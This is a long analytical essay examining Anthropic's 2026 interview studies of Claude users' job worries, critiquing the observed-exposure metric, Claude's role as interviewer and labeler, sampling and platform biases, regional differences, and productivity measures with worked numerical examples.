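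Anthropic did measure agreement between Claude and human raters in a 2025 study of conversations with Claude. Three raters first labeled 11 conversations independently and settled their disagreements. They then labeled 100 conversations on their own, and Anthropic compared their labels with Claude's. The labels covered the type of conversation, whether it involved creating content, and whether Claude had pushed back against the user. Agreement ranged from 84.3% to 93.9%, depending on the comparison.

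These figures suggest that Claude can sort conversations much as a person would, at least when the categories are fairly clear. It takes subtler judgment to tell whether a worried remark concerns the speaker's own job in the near future. The 100 conversations were also ordinary chats rather than interviews, and they came from users who had chosen to send data to Anthropic, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug.

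High overall agreement wouldn't show that the classifier is reliable. If 10% of people say their job is under threat, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be right 90% of the time. The lopsided classifier in the first example is right about 97.2% of the teachers and 91.8% of the engineers. In an even mix of the two, it would score 94.5%, slightly above the best result from 2025, while producing a false gap of 5.4 percentage points between them. A random sample of 100 would contain only about ten worried people, too few to show how many of them Claude misses.

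A small check by human coders could show whether Claude wrongly labeled unworried respondents as worried more often in some occupations than in others. With about 200 unworried respondents from each of two occupations, the coders would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 8%. Including some worried respondents would bring the total to about 450 transcripts, which would take each coder about a week to read. The coders should not see Claude's labels, and ideally someone would first remove any mention of occupation from the transcripts.

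Anthropic could also take a few hundred transcripts from software engineers, change the occupation to teacher and leave everything else the same. If Claude then flagged fewer of the transcripts, the occupation would be affecting the label.

Outsiders can try some of this on the transcripts that Anthropic released from its test with 1,250 professionals. Anthropic could also use the questionnaire from that test to check how well Claude infers occupations, though Claude would probably do better on interviews about work than on a conversation that began with another topic, such as broken wifi.

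### Claude as interviewer, coder and subject

In the developer's transcript, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, Anthropic Interviewer introduces itself as "an AI asking about AI" and calls the arrangement "a bit self-referential". It became more so afterwards, when Claude coded the answers. (Respondents were free to discuss other companies' AI as well, and Anthropic removed the names of those products.)

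Cotter and colleagues argue that an interviewer without a personal perspective is not necessarily neutral. AI systems learn from existing data and can reproduce the dominant stereotypes of their time, as well as the views of the companies that build them. By their argument, having no career to protect and no hostility toward programmers would not be enough to make Claude neutral.

Stereotypes are a greater danger to the comparison between occupations than a bias in favour of AI. Such a bias would probably lead Claude to play down threats to jobs in general, which would lower the figures but wouldn't obviously make engineers look more worried than teachers.

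A stereotype about programmers could have affected both the follow-up questions and the labels, and the two errors would then add up. Separate interviewers and labelers might not share the same assumptions.

Having another company's model recode the interviews would be an easy way to test for bias particular to Claude. It would be less useful for detecting common stereotypes, since the leading models learn from much of the same text. Human coders have stereotypes too, but they can work without knowing the respondent's occupation and discuss their disagreements. Neither method could capture worries that respondents never mentioned.

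In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study sensitive data on how people use Claude: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The groups chose their own research questions, and Anthropic released the combined data from each project after an additional privacy audit. Those studies did not cover the December interviews. A similar arrangement for the interviews would let outside researchers define job threat themselves and check whether the differences between occupations still appeared.

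Massenkoff and Huang acknowledge in the April report that their inferences about occupation, career stage and other characteristics "could be wrong", but they don't say in which direction the errors are likely to bias the results. They also call the large share of economic concerns "a strong signal in itself". This is partly right, because people who raise a subject unprompted probably care about it. The argument works better for the overall level of worry than for the comparison between occupations, which depends on whether engineers and teachers were equally likely to mention their concerns.

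Anthropic now runs a monthly survey that asks about work directly, which removes much of the guessing about what it means when a respondent doesn't mention work. Claude still conducts the interviews.

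## Job worry and Claude use, occupation by occupation

Anthropic's April study compared occupations by observed exposure, a score from 0% to 100% for each US occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) had introduced the measure seven weeks earlier in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They designed it to identify, before any losses showed up in employment statistics, which jobs AI might displace.

### How the score works

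The calculation starts from O*NET's list of tasks for an occupation. A task has to pass two tests before it counts at all.

The first is whether a language model could speed the task up in principle. Massenkoff and McCrory took the answers from Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, who rated O*NET's tasks in 2023 using human raters and GPT-4. A task got a 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, a 0.5 if the model would need extra software, such as a search tool, to do so, and a 0 otherwise. A task needs at least 0.5 to pass, and about 44% of tasks fail, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026).

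The task must also turn up often enough in Claude's logs. Steele and Cruz give the threshold as 0.0025% of Claude's traffic, or about 100 conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory looked for work-related use in logs from August and November 2025. Where O*NET lists several nearly identical tasks, they split the conversations among those tasks.

A task that passes both tests gets a score that depends on how people use Claude for it:

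task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

If people always hand the task over to Claude, the score is 1. If they always work on it together with Claude, the score is 0.5, and an even mix gives 0.75. A task that fails either test scores 0. The occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by working time:

observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × task score)

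A hypothetical clerk spends 40% of her time entering data, which people always hand over to Claude, and 30% writing letters, which people always draft together with Claude. She spends the other 30% answering the phone, which Claude doesn't do. Her occupation's exposure is 40% × 1 + 30% × 0.5 + 30% × 0, or 55%.

In April, Anthropic described observed exposure as "the percentage of a job's tasks for which Claude is used". This is shorthand. Read literally, it would mean that Claude is used for 70% of the work in the clerk's occupation. Under the formula, an occupation in which people did everything together with Claude and handed nothing over to it would score only 50%, less than the clerk's, so a score above 50% always means that people are handing over part of the work.

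The half weight for augmentative use is a judgment call. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they had to make such choices at every step, including how much use counts as significant. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed, which supports comparisons between the most and least exposed occupations. A result stated per 10 points of exposure is less robust, because a different weight would change the size of the scores even if it didn't change their order. If augmentative use counted for a quarter instead of a half, most scores would shrink, and the same difference in worry would correspond to fewer points of exposure.

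Estimates of working time are another source of uncertainty. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) uses a different exposure measure to compare weighting tasks by O*NET's core and supplemental categories with weighting them by estimated time. The choice made little difference for telemarketers (90.0% against 85.9%) or payroll clerks (87.5% against 90.0%), but it moved some occupations into or out of the 25 most exposed. Steele and Cruz report that Massenkoff and McCrory found their own measure changed little with time weights.

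The ratings from 2023 are also getting old. Eloundou's team assumed a model that could take in 2,000 words at a time and lacked recent facts. If Claude can now do a task that the raters ruled out, the task still scores 0. This excluded little, though, because tasks rated 0 made up only 3% of the use Anthropic had observed. Observed exposure also counts failed attempts the same as successful ones, although Anthropic (2026) had started measuring how often Claude succeeds at what people ask of it.

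### Programmers at 75%, cooks at zero

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%, according to The Decoder. Even if all of a programmer's tasks passed both tests, people would have to hand over about half of the work to Claude for the score to reach 74.5%.

These occupations are far from typical. Steele and Cruz put the average across occupations at 8%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Even computer and mathematical occupations as a group reach only 33%, although language models could speed up 94% of their work according to Eloundou's ratings. The group includes software developers, whom the US classification lists separately from computer programmers.

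About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations with a score of zero. Zero means that none of the occupation's tasks passed both tests, but people in these jobs may still use Claude, for example to scale up a recipe.

Low use can also have causes other than AI's limits. People may be slow to adopt AI, or may use another company's product. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses Anthropic's logs to calibrate a separate exposure index but does not treat them as ground truth. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, which a language model could speed up but which they had not seen Claude do. They mention legal constraints and the need for special software as common reasons for such gaps.

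High usage figures can also be misleading, because Clio matches conversations to tasks by content alone. The landscaper who was building a music application, for example, probably added to the count for software tasks. The programmers' 74.5% therefore reflects everyone's use of Claude for programming, including use by people who have never held a programming job.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their exposure scores with the official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure, a relationship they call slight. The fitted line puts programmers' projected growth about 4.5 points below that of an occupation with no exposure. The projections for the occupations Anthropic flags are mixed, as TechInformed pointed out, though programmers are among those expected to shrink, by 6%.

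Eloundou's ratings alone had no such link with the projections. This is some evidence that the logs contain useful information that ratings of what a model could do in theory lack. But the projections are forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic increase in unemployment in the most exposed occupations.

### How large the difference in worry is

For the April study, Anthropic plotted perceived job threat against observed exposure for each occupation and fitted a straight line. On that line, perceived threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. Respondents in the top quarter by exposure reported a threat three times as often as those in the bottom quarter.

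The line implies that the share of people who say AI threatens their job is 9.7 points (7.45 × 1.3) higher among computer programmers than in an occupation with zero exposure, such as cooks. This is the largest gap the line can produce. For two occupations one standard deviation apart in exposure, the expected gap is about 1.6 points.

The main text of the April report doesn't say what share of people in either quarter felt threatened, but the two published results allow a rough estimate. If the top quarter's share is three times the bottom quarter's, the gap between them is twice the bottom quarter's share. On the fitted line, that gap can't be more than 9.7 points, so the bottom quarter's share is at most about 5% and the top quarter's at most about 15%. The real figures are probably lower, because most people in the top quarter are less exposed than programmers. If the two quarters had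 average exposures of 45% and 5%, the shares would be 7.8% and 2.6%. (Averages for large groups need not fall exactly on the line, so these numbers are only approximate.)

Even in the most exposed occupations, the great majority of respondents did not describe a threat to their own job, so "three times as often" probably compares two small minorities.

In the main text, Anthropic gives no margin of error for the slope and no figure for how closely the occupations follow the line. Occupations with few respondents will scatter around the line by chance. If an occupation had 50 respondents and a true share of 6%, the measured share would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, more than twice the expected difference between occupations one standard deviation apart. With 5,000 respondents, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. The slope could also depend on whether the fit gave an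 occupation with a handful of respondents, such as dentists, the same weight as one with thousands, such as software engineers.

### Why worry might rise with exposure

The most direct explanation for the worry is that people have watched AI do parts of their own work. If so, worry should follow what people use Claude for more closely than it follows Eloundou's ratings of what a language model could do in theory. Anthropic could test this by plotting worry against those ratings instead of observed use, as Massenkoff and McCrory did with the employment projections. Occupations with high ratings and little observed use would be the most informative. If people in them worried as much as programmers do, this explanation would be a poor one.

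Programmers may instead be repeating what they have read about programmers. An easy way to check is to leave out computing occupations and see whether the slope remains. Anthropic did this for its finding that high-paid workers reported the largest productivity gains, and the finding held. The main text mentions no such check for job threat, where it would help most.

Customer service representatives and data entry keyers would also be a useful comparison, since they are nearly as exposed as programmers. If they worried just as much, the pattern would not be limited to programmers. News coverage could still be an influence, though, because people have been predicting the automation of call centres and data entry for years. That coverage may also be accurate. A programmer who reads that AI now writes a lot of code has learned something true about her occupation, even if she has hardly used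 AI herself.

Workers in exposed occupations also differ from other workers in ways that have little to do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found that US workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47% more on average than those with zero exposure, and that 17.4% of them have a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the zero-exposure group. People who have invested years in a professional career may talk about its future more readily than people who see their job as temporary.

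Such differences can account for much of an apparent link with exposure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compared 754 US occupations on two other exposure measures and found that the more exposed ones tended to have less hazardous, dirty or monotonous working conditions. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, education and training, and wages, the link became much weaker, and on the measure based on Eloundou's ratings it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Anthropic fitted its line without such adjustments, so part of the slope could reflect a difference between desk jobs and physical jobs.

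Self-selection could produce a slope even if worry were equally common in every occupation. Suppose 10% of programmers and 10% of teachers with Claude accounts feel that AI threatens their jobs, and 2% of the unworried people in both groups accept an interview invitation. If 3% of the worried programmers accept but only 1% of the worried teachers do, perhaps because worried teachers want little to do with AI, then 14.3% of the interviewed programmers and 5.3% of the interviewed teachers would be worried. This almost threefold difference requires worried programmers to be three times as likely as worried teachers to take part, which seems like a lot, but a milder imbalance could still explain some of the slope.

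How much people use Claude could matter in a similar way, because respondents from exposed occupations may use it more, and heavy users may have more to say about AI and work in general, including their fears. Anthropic could compare people from different occupations who use Claude about equally often. This is feasible because Anthropic has linked answers to individual use in its monthly survey.

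Claude's errors in labeling the interviews could also have widened the gap, though they would have to be large and very uneven to explain all of it.

These explanations could all be true at once, and workers' own experience of AI probably plays some part. But the line rises by only about 10 points over its whole length, so a bias of 3 or 4 points between programmers and cooks would account for a third or more of the difference.

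### From occupations to individual people

Because each respondent has the exposure score of their occupation, the comparison doesn't show that the people who use Claude most are the most worried. The pattern among individuals could even run the other way, as in this made-up example with 100 programmers and 100 teachers:

| | Heavy users of Claude | Light users of Claude | All |
|---|---|---|---|
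| Programmers | 80 people, 10% worried | 20 people, 20% worried | 12% worried |
| Teachers | 20 people, 2% worried | 80 people, 5% worried | 4.4% worried |

The occupation with more heavy users has nearly three times as much worry, but within each occupation, heavy users worry less than light users. Perhaps heavy users have found a way to benefit from AI, while light users expect to fall behind. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them.

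Programmers as a group could well be more worried than teachers even if those who use Claude most are the least worried programmers. The heaviest delegators in Anthropic's monthly survey were optimistic, which makes this a realistic possibility, although they were different respondents answering different questions.

The exposure scores also rely on O*NET, which lists what people do in US occupations, but about 57,000 of the 80,508 respondents lived outside North America. An accountant in Lagos may spend more of the day on paper records than one in Chicago, yet both would get the same score. If these mismatches were random, they would add noise to the scores and probably make the slope look flatter than it is.

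They could also be systematic. For example, concern about jobs and the economy was more common in North America than in Sub-Saharan Africa. If a larger share of the North American respondents were programmers, a difference between regions would look partly like a difference between occupations. Fitting the line to the roughly 23,000 North American respondents alone would remove most of this problem and should still leave enough people in the larger occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory say their method can be extended to other countries and that they intend to apply it to new settings.

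### "Spread fairly evenly across job categories"

In March, Anthropic found that worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly, using the wide measure, which includes worry about other people's jobs. That alone could explain why the April result differs.

Suppose 18% of software engineers and 18% of teachers talk about displacement. Half of those engineers mean their own job, so perceived job threat among engineers is 9%. A sixth of those teachers do, so it is 3% among teachers. Worry is then equal in the two groups on the March measure, but three times as high among engineers on the April measure.

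This requires a larger share of teachers than engineers to worry only about other people's jobs (15% against 9% in the example). Anthropic could check this by publishing both measures for the same occupations.

The broad March categories could also have hidden differences between occupations. They included lawyers, academics, tradespeople, entrepreneurs, freelancers and "institutional employees", a group that might contain both a programmer and a receptionist.

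The findings may conflict less than the wording suggests. The April trend line predicts a gap in job worry of only 4.3 percentage points between a category with zero exposure and computing as a whole, which has 33% exposure. If general worry about displacement differed by the same amount, it might be 16% in one broad category and about 20% in another, and "fairly evenly" would be a reasonable description.

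Freelance creatives, the group whose fears were most grounded in experience, were an exception to the March report's statement. Among them, 17% described economic precarity from AI that they had already lived through, while only 4% of all respondents had seen displacement first-hand. Worry about the future of work in general, including other people's work, varied less.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the April report's discussion. People in exposed occupations were more likely to say AI threatened their own job. It is much less clear whether they were more worried about AI's effect on employment overall.

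### Whose conversations count

Results can change considerably depending on which platform's logs a researcher uses. Yin and Ogut argued in *Who Uses AI?* (May 2026) that exposure scores like Anthropic's mix how suitable AI is for an occupation with how many people in that occupation use a particular product.

Computing occupations have 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32.3% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 51.7% of those through its API in the latest logs examined. Arts and media occupations are also overrepresented, with 1.4% of jobs and 10.4% of consumer conversations. Construction, repair, production and transport together have 22.6% of jobs and 1.8% of consumer conversations. Computing therefore has about 120 times as many consumer conversations per worker as these manual occupations.

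The contrast was much smaller in a December 2024 survey of US workers, in which 47.9% of those in computing had used generative AI at work in the previous month, compared with 20.4% of those in manual occupations. The two ratios needn't match, because the survey counted people and the logs count conversations. But the survey suggests that a fair number of manual workers use AI at work and hardly show up in Claude's logs.

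Some of the distortion may come from matching conversations to tasks. Yin and Ogut cite a finding that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", though only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include this task. An office manager who asks for help with a letter can add to the apparent exposure of editors.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of platform matters by running the same statistical model of US employment with ten measures of AI exposure, eight from various releases of Anthropic's data and two from Microsoft's Copilot. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer service, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment after 2022. With the latest, the fall was 0.22 points, or 1.9 times as large, although the workers and their jobs were the same.

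They also rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure separately from consumer and API logs. The consumer versions gave small negative estimates and the API versions gave small positive ones, though none of the positive estimates was distinguishable from zero. The difference still shows that two sets of logs from the same company aren't interchangeable.

Yin and Ogut then tried to correct for who uses each platform. They divided each occupation's score by its overrepresentation:

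overrepresentation = share of platform conversations ÷ share of US jobs

This reduced the employment estimate by 93% for Anthropic's measure and by 42% for Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. It also weakened the link between Anthropic's measure and official job projections. Each standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.38 percentage points less projected growth, down from 0.70.

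The correction probably goes too far for Anthropic's measure. Computing occupations are overrepresented by a factor of 9.5, and dividing the programmers' 74.5% by that would give less than 8%. This is not a believable estimate of how much of a programmer's work people do with Claude. As Steele and Cruz describe the formula, a task counts in full once it passes the threshold, and further conversations add nothing unless they change the automated share. Dividing would make sense if the score grew in proportion to the number of conversations.

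Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range, under an assumption about how the remaining biases behave. If the correction is too strong, the true value may be closer to the original estimate.

Their main point still holds despite this objection, because who uses the platform still affects which tasks reach the threshold. If two tasks suit Claude equally well, but a million people do one and 5,000 do the other, the first can easily pass 100 conversations while the second may never reach that number. The rarer task then scores zero, even if everyone who does it would benefit from AI.

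Across other sources of exposure data, even the direction of the link with job projections varies. One standard deviation more exposure went with 1.50 points less projected growth when Yin and Ogut used Copilot data, but 1.74 points more when they used ChatGPT data. The ChatGPT figure deserves little weight because OpenAI had published usage for only five broad occupational groups. But the more detailed survey of workers gave a similar result, with 1.67 points more growth.

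This criticism is more damaging to studies of the whole labour market than to the comparison with worry. The April respondents were all Claude users, so Claude's logs are a reasonable guide to what they might have seen AI do. The contrast between the top and bottom quarters also doesn't depend much on the date of the logs. When Yin and Ogut compared Claude's consumer data from December 2024 and February 2026, 41.8% of occupations had moved to a different quarter, but only 4.4% had moved by two quarters or more, so few can have moved from the bottom to the top.

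The 1.3-point slope is less reliable, because respondents may also use ChatGPT, or Copilot at work, and their fears could reflect those products as much as Claude. A different exposure measure might change the slope or the occupations that stand out. Anthropic said in June 2026 that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and it changed how it collects usage data. It could repeat the April comparison with the newer logs, with Copilot scores and with the survey of workers.

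No set of logs would make up for missing respondents, though. After Yin and Ogut's correction, the most exposed occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, instead of statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. These are large occupations with relatively few Claude conversations, and the interviews left out people who used Claude only through an employer.

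## How worry varied with career stage, region and gains from AI

The April study gives every programmer the same exposure score, regardless of seniority. Anthropic therefore compared seniority levels using career stages, which Claude had inferred for about half of the respondents. Early-career respondents were "much more likely" than senior ones to voice a perceived job threat, but Anthropic showed the percentages only as bars in a chart. Ninzaverse, a newsletter, estimated them by eye at about 8% of early-career respondents and about 4% of senior ones, counting only people Claude had placed at each stage. These estimates could be off by about half a percentage point.

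One fifth of respondents voiced concern about displacement, so most respondents were apparently not describing an immediate threat to their own job.

The gap is too large to be chance, since a 4-point difference between two groups of 5,000 people would have a standard error of about half a point. It is harder to say what the two groups have in common besides age and experience.

A higher share of software engineers among early-career respondents could explain why they worry more than senior respondents only if the difference in mix were extreme. If 10% of software engineers and 3% of everyone else felt threatened at every career stage, software engineers would have to make up about 71% of the early-career group and 14% of the senior group to produce rates of 8% and 4%.

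Business ownership could explain the gap more easily. Claude had placed many people in the senior group because they ran their own businesses, and an owner has no boss who could replace her with AI. If 8% of employees feel threatened at every age, but only 1% of owners do, then 4% of a senior group that is 57% owners would feel threatened. Comparing junior employees with senior employees would show whether ownership explains the gap, but the main text of the report doesn't make that comparison.

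Students, on the other hand, could lower the share of early-career people who described a threat to their job. Claude put several people in this group because they mentioned homework, and a student without a job is unlikely to describe a threat to one. If a third of the group were students without jobs, the share among juniors who work would be 12% instead of 8%.

Juniors also have good reason to worry more, because employers tend to give them simpler tasks, which are easier to hand to an AI. Anthropic considers the result consistent with its own tentative evidence that US employers have slowed their hiring of young workers.

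### Differences between regions

Anthropic did not publish perceived job threat by region. The March report gives regional figures only for the much broader concern about jobs and the economy. The percentages below are shares of each region's respondents. Anthropic rounded the respondent counts to the nearest thousand.

| Region | Jobs-and-economy concern | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 24.6% | 23,000 |
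| Oceania | 24.3% | 2,000 |
| Western Europe | 22.5% | 15,000 |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 22.1% | 9,000 |
| East Asia | 21.9% | 10,000 |
| South Asia | 21.5% | 5,000 |
| Middle East | 19.9% | 2,000 |
| Southeast Asia | 19.3% | 3,000 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18.5% | 8,000 |
| North Africa | 18.2% | 1,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18.2% | 2,000 |
| Central Asia | 15.9% | Fewer than 500 |

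Central Asia's last place is uncertain because the region had at most 500 respondents. Its figure has a margin of error of at least 3 points, so it could easily be level with North Africa. The contrast between North America and Latin America is much more certain because thousands of people took part in each region.

Anthropic offers several explanations for the lower concern in poorer regions. Perhaps few people there have seen AI enter their daily work yet, and people may have more pressing economic problems. Claude's users in these regions may be early adopters who are keen on new technology. People in emerging economies also tend to see technology as a way to advance economically.

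Part of the difference comes from people who raised no concerns. They made up 18% of respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in North America. Among people with at least one concern, about 22% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 27% in North America mentioned jobs or the economy. Excluding people with no concerns therefore narrows the gap from 6.4 points to about 4.5.

The same adjustment gives a different result for South Asia, where 17% of respondents had no concerns. Among the rest, about 26% mentioned jobs or the economy, almost the same share as in North America. People in poorer regions generally worried less often about matters such as governance and misinformation, but unreliable answers and jobs remained among their top concerns.

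Regions with more concern about jobs and the economy tended to have more respondents with a negative view of AI, with a correlation of about 0.73 across the twelve regions. That doesn't show that job worries made people negative, since people who dislike AI may also be readier to list its harms. Claude also applied the same labels to responses in 70 languages, and it may recognize a worry more reliably in English than in Uzbek.

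### Freelance creatives

Freelance creatives had the most evenly mixed experience of AI. In the March analysis, 23% of them had already gained from it economically, compared with 19% of all respondents. But 17% had already become less secure because of it, about four times the 4% of all respondents who had seen displacement.

The visual-effects artist used Claude Code for work and had lost small jobs to video generators. Anthropic describes AI as both a tool and a competitor for this group.

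Gains and fears overlapped less in most other groups. Anthropic measured the correlation between mentions of a benefit and mentions of the matching harm. It was 0.16 for economic gain and displacement, compared with an average of 0.25 for the five pairs studied. People who talked about getting ahead with AI were only slightly more likely than others to talk about displacement.

### What a productivity score of 5.1 means

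For the April report, Claude rated how much respondents said AI had changed their productivity, on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 means less productive, a 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 mean increasingly large gains. Most scales of this kind put "no change" in the middle, at 4, but putting it at 2 leaves more levels for distinguishing modest gains from huge ones.

The mean productivity rating was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". This is about three levels above 2, the rating for no change. One person who scored a 5 had done a four-hour job in half the time. Another with a 7 had built a website in four or five days instead of months, and one with a 2 had needed several attempts to get working code out of AI. The levels don't represent equal steps in time saved, so the mean can't be converted into a percentage of hours saved.

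The mean also leaves out the 42% of respondents who gave no clear indication about their productivity. Another 3% reported neutral or negative effects, which is about one in twenty of those who gave a clear indication. The remaining 55% or so, about 44,000 people, reported a gain. If AI had made no difference to any of the 42%, the mean for all respondents would fall to about 3.8, a much smaller gain.

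Asking whether AI had ever taken a step towards people's vision probably raised the productivity scores, because it prompted them to look for a success. Someone who saves ten minutes on an ordinary day and once built a website in a week will talk about the website. Even so, 19% of respondents said AI had fallen short of their vision, far more than the 3% with neutral or negative productivity. The two figures measure different things, since AI can speed up a person's emails without bringing them closer to their vision, but people were clearly willing to report disappointment when a question invited it.

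### Founders, programmers and a landscaper

Anthropic sorted respondents into four groups by the median US wage of their inferred occupation. The best-paid quarter reported the largest gains from AI, though some of the lowest-paid workers also reported large gains. Among occupational groups, managers reported the largest gains, followed by computing workers, while legal and scientific workers reported the smallest.

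The wage comparison uses US pay for each respondent's occupation rather than the respondent's own earnings, which matters most for managers. Anthropic notes that the respondents in management were mostly entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business. Management is among the best-paid occupational groups in the US, so a founder in Lagos with no revenue could be counted as highly paid. Founders may therefore account for a good part of the high gains at the top of the pay scale. Anthropic checked that these gains did not depend on computing occupations, but the main text mentions no similar check that excludes management.

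The average gains for low-paid occupations include scores from people who used AI for side projects. The delivery driver used it for an e-commerce business, and the landscaper for a music application. Both may have gained a lot, but their scores don't show that AI helped with deliveries or landscaping. Another low-paid respondent, a customer service representative, used AI for the job itself, to adapt an earlier reply for a new customer. Anthropic doesn't say in the main text how many cases there were of each kind.

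Better-paid workers may still gain more within their jobs. In an earlier analysis of usage data, Anthropic found that Claude sped up complex tasks more than simple ones. Claude also failed more often on complex tasks, which reduced this advantage but didn't eliminate it. This evidence comes from tasks rather than self-reports, so founders and side projects can't explain it in the same way.

The lawyers' low scores also need careful interpretation. One lawyer complained that AI strayed from precise instructions every time. In March, nearly half of lawyers had experienced AI's unreliability first-hand, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real help with decisions. A lawyer who gets better advice but has to check every citation might have benefited a good deal without working faster.

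### New abilities and faster work

Among users who explicitly mentioned effects on productivity, 48% described being able to do things they couldn't do before (a gain in scope), and 40% emphasized speed. Fewer mentioned better quality, such as more thorough checks of contracts and code, or lower cost.

Gains in scope and speed are hard to separate. Anthropic's example of speed is an accountant who built a tool that cut a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes. But if the accountant couldn't have built such a tool without AI, the gain in speed came from a gain in scope.

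The Decoder's *Claude survey* (2026) argues that the sample favours gains in scope, meaning new kinds of work, because many employees whose company gave them an AI tool to finish existing work sooner could not take part. People who use AI on their own account, or to run a one-person business, are more likely than those employees to try something new.

A different mix of independent users and employees could easily reverse the ranking of scope and speed. Suppose 60% of independent users mention scope and 25% mention speed, while 30% of employees mention scope and 60% mention speed. If three in five respondents are independent, 48% mention scope and 39% mention speed, almost exactly what Anthropic found. If only one in five is independent, the figures become 36% and 53%. An 8-point lead for scope among these users is therefore weak evidence about the workforce.

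The Decoder also points out that Anthropic did not measure whether the side projects succeeded. One respondent with no technical background claimed to now be a "full stack developer", someone who can build every part of a web application. This person can probably make applications that were out of reach before, but knowing whether anyone would pay for them would help more in judging the threat to professional developers.

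### Who was said to benefit

Only about a quarter of respondents, roughly 20,000 people, indicated who benefited from their productivity gains. Most of them named themselves, citing faster tasks, new abilities or free time. Another 10% (some 2,000 people, or about 2.5% of all respondents) said employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. Smaller shares mentioned AI companies or thought AI would do more harm than good overall.

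Employers may well be getting more of the benefit than these figures suggest, since Anthropic Interviewer had no scripted question about who benefits. In the March analysis, 18% of all respondents described productivity gains that proved illusory, almost all of them from experience. Some had to spend the saved time checking AI's work, and others had become busier because people now expected more of them. One freelance software engineer in France said that the ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all, and that you had to run faster and faster to stay in place. The March category is broader than "employers or clients get more work", but the 18% figure suggests that far more than 2.5% had lost at least part of their gains.

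Anthropic reports that 60% of early-career workers said they themselves benefited from AI, compared with 80% of senior professionals. These are almost certainly percentages of the people who named a beneficiary, since three quarters of respondents named nobody. They also cover only people whose career stage Claude could infer. If naming a beneficiary were unrelated to revealing career stage, about an eighth of the sample, or 10,000 people, would have done both.

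The 20-point gap could come from who owns the business rather than from age or experience. When a firm becomes more productive, its owner benefits, but a junior employee who finishes early may just get another task. Business owners therefore also complicate the comparison behind Ninzaverse's conclusion that juniors face more of the risk and get less of the reward, though that conclusion may still be true.

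Some of the losses fall on people outside the interview, so counting the users who benefited can't show how much of their gain was someone else's loss. One respondent valued AI because they couldn't afford a social media manager, so no manager lost work. But the clients who replaced the visual-effects artist with video generators could also have truthfully told Anthropic that the benefits went to them.

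### The U-shaped link between speed and worry

Anthropic also compared perceived job threat with how much faster AI had made people's work. It scored speedup on a separate scale from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), with 4 meaning no change. On the productivity scale, no change is a 2.

Perceived job threat was high among people whom AI had slowed down. Among the rest, it rose steadily with the speedup score, so the chart is U-shaped. Ninzaverse reads the bar for "much faster" as the tallest. Anthropic gives no percentages in the main text and doesn't say how many people each bar represents. The group that AI had slowed down is probably small, since only 3% of respondents reported neutral or negative effects on their productivity.

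Anthropic explains the two ends of the U differently. At one end, some fine artists and writers found AI too rigid to help with their own work, but feared that its spread among clients and competitors would leave them with fewer jobs. At the other, Anthropic suggests that people who had become much faster may see their jobs as less secure because the time needed to do them is shrinking quickly.

This second explanation makes economic sense. Suppose that tasks like the accountant's, which now take an eighth of the time, used to make up a quarter of an accountant's working week. The same work then takes 0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 8, or about 78% of the time. A firm with ten accountants could manage with eight, unless it found about 28% more work for them. An accountant who has seen her own tasks speed up this much could work out what it might mean for her job without reading about it in the news.

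But occupation alone could produce the whole U, even if speed had no effect on anyone's worry. In the following made-up example, 12% of artists, 12% of programmers and 3% of teachers feel that AI threatens their jobs, however much faster or slower it has made them:

| Effect of AI on speed | Artists | Programmers | Teachers | Share who feel threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 60% | 10% | 30% | 9.3% |
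| No change | 10% | 10% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Somewhat faster | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.6% |
| Much faster | 5% | 75% | 20% | 10.2% |

The pattern appears because artists are common among those AI slowed down and programmers are common among those it sped up most. Anthropic explains the left end of the U in much the same way. The explanation is also plausible for the right end, since computing occupations reported some of the largest productivity gains and have high observed exposure, and workers in more exposed occupations worried more about their jobs.

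The best evidence against a purely occupational explanation comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), which asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Among people in the same broad occupational group who used AI at work, workers' estimates were 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of use a week, after adjusting for gender, race, age and education. That is a modest rise for a large difference in use, since the median user spent five hours a week with AI.

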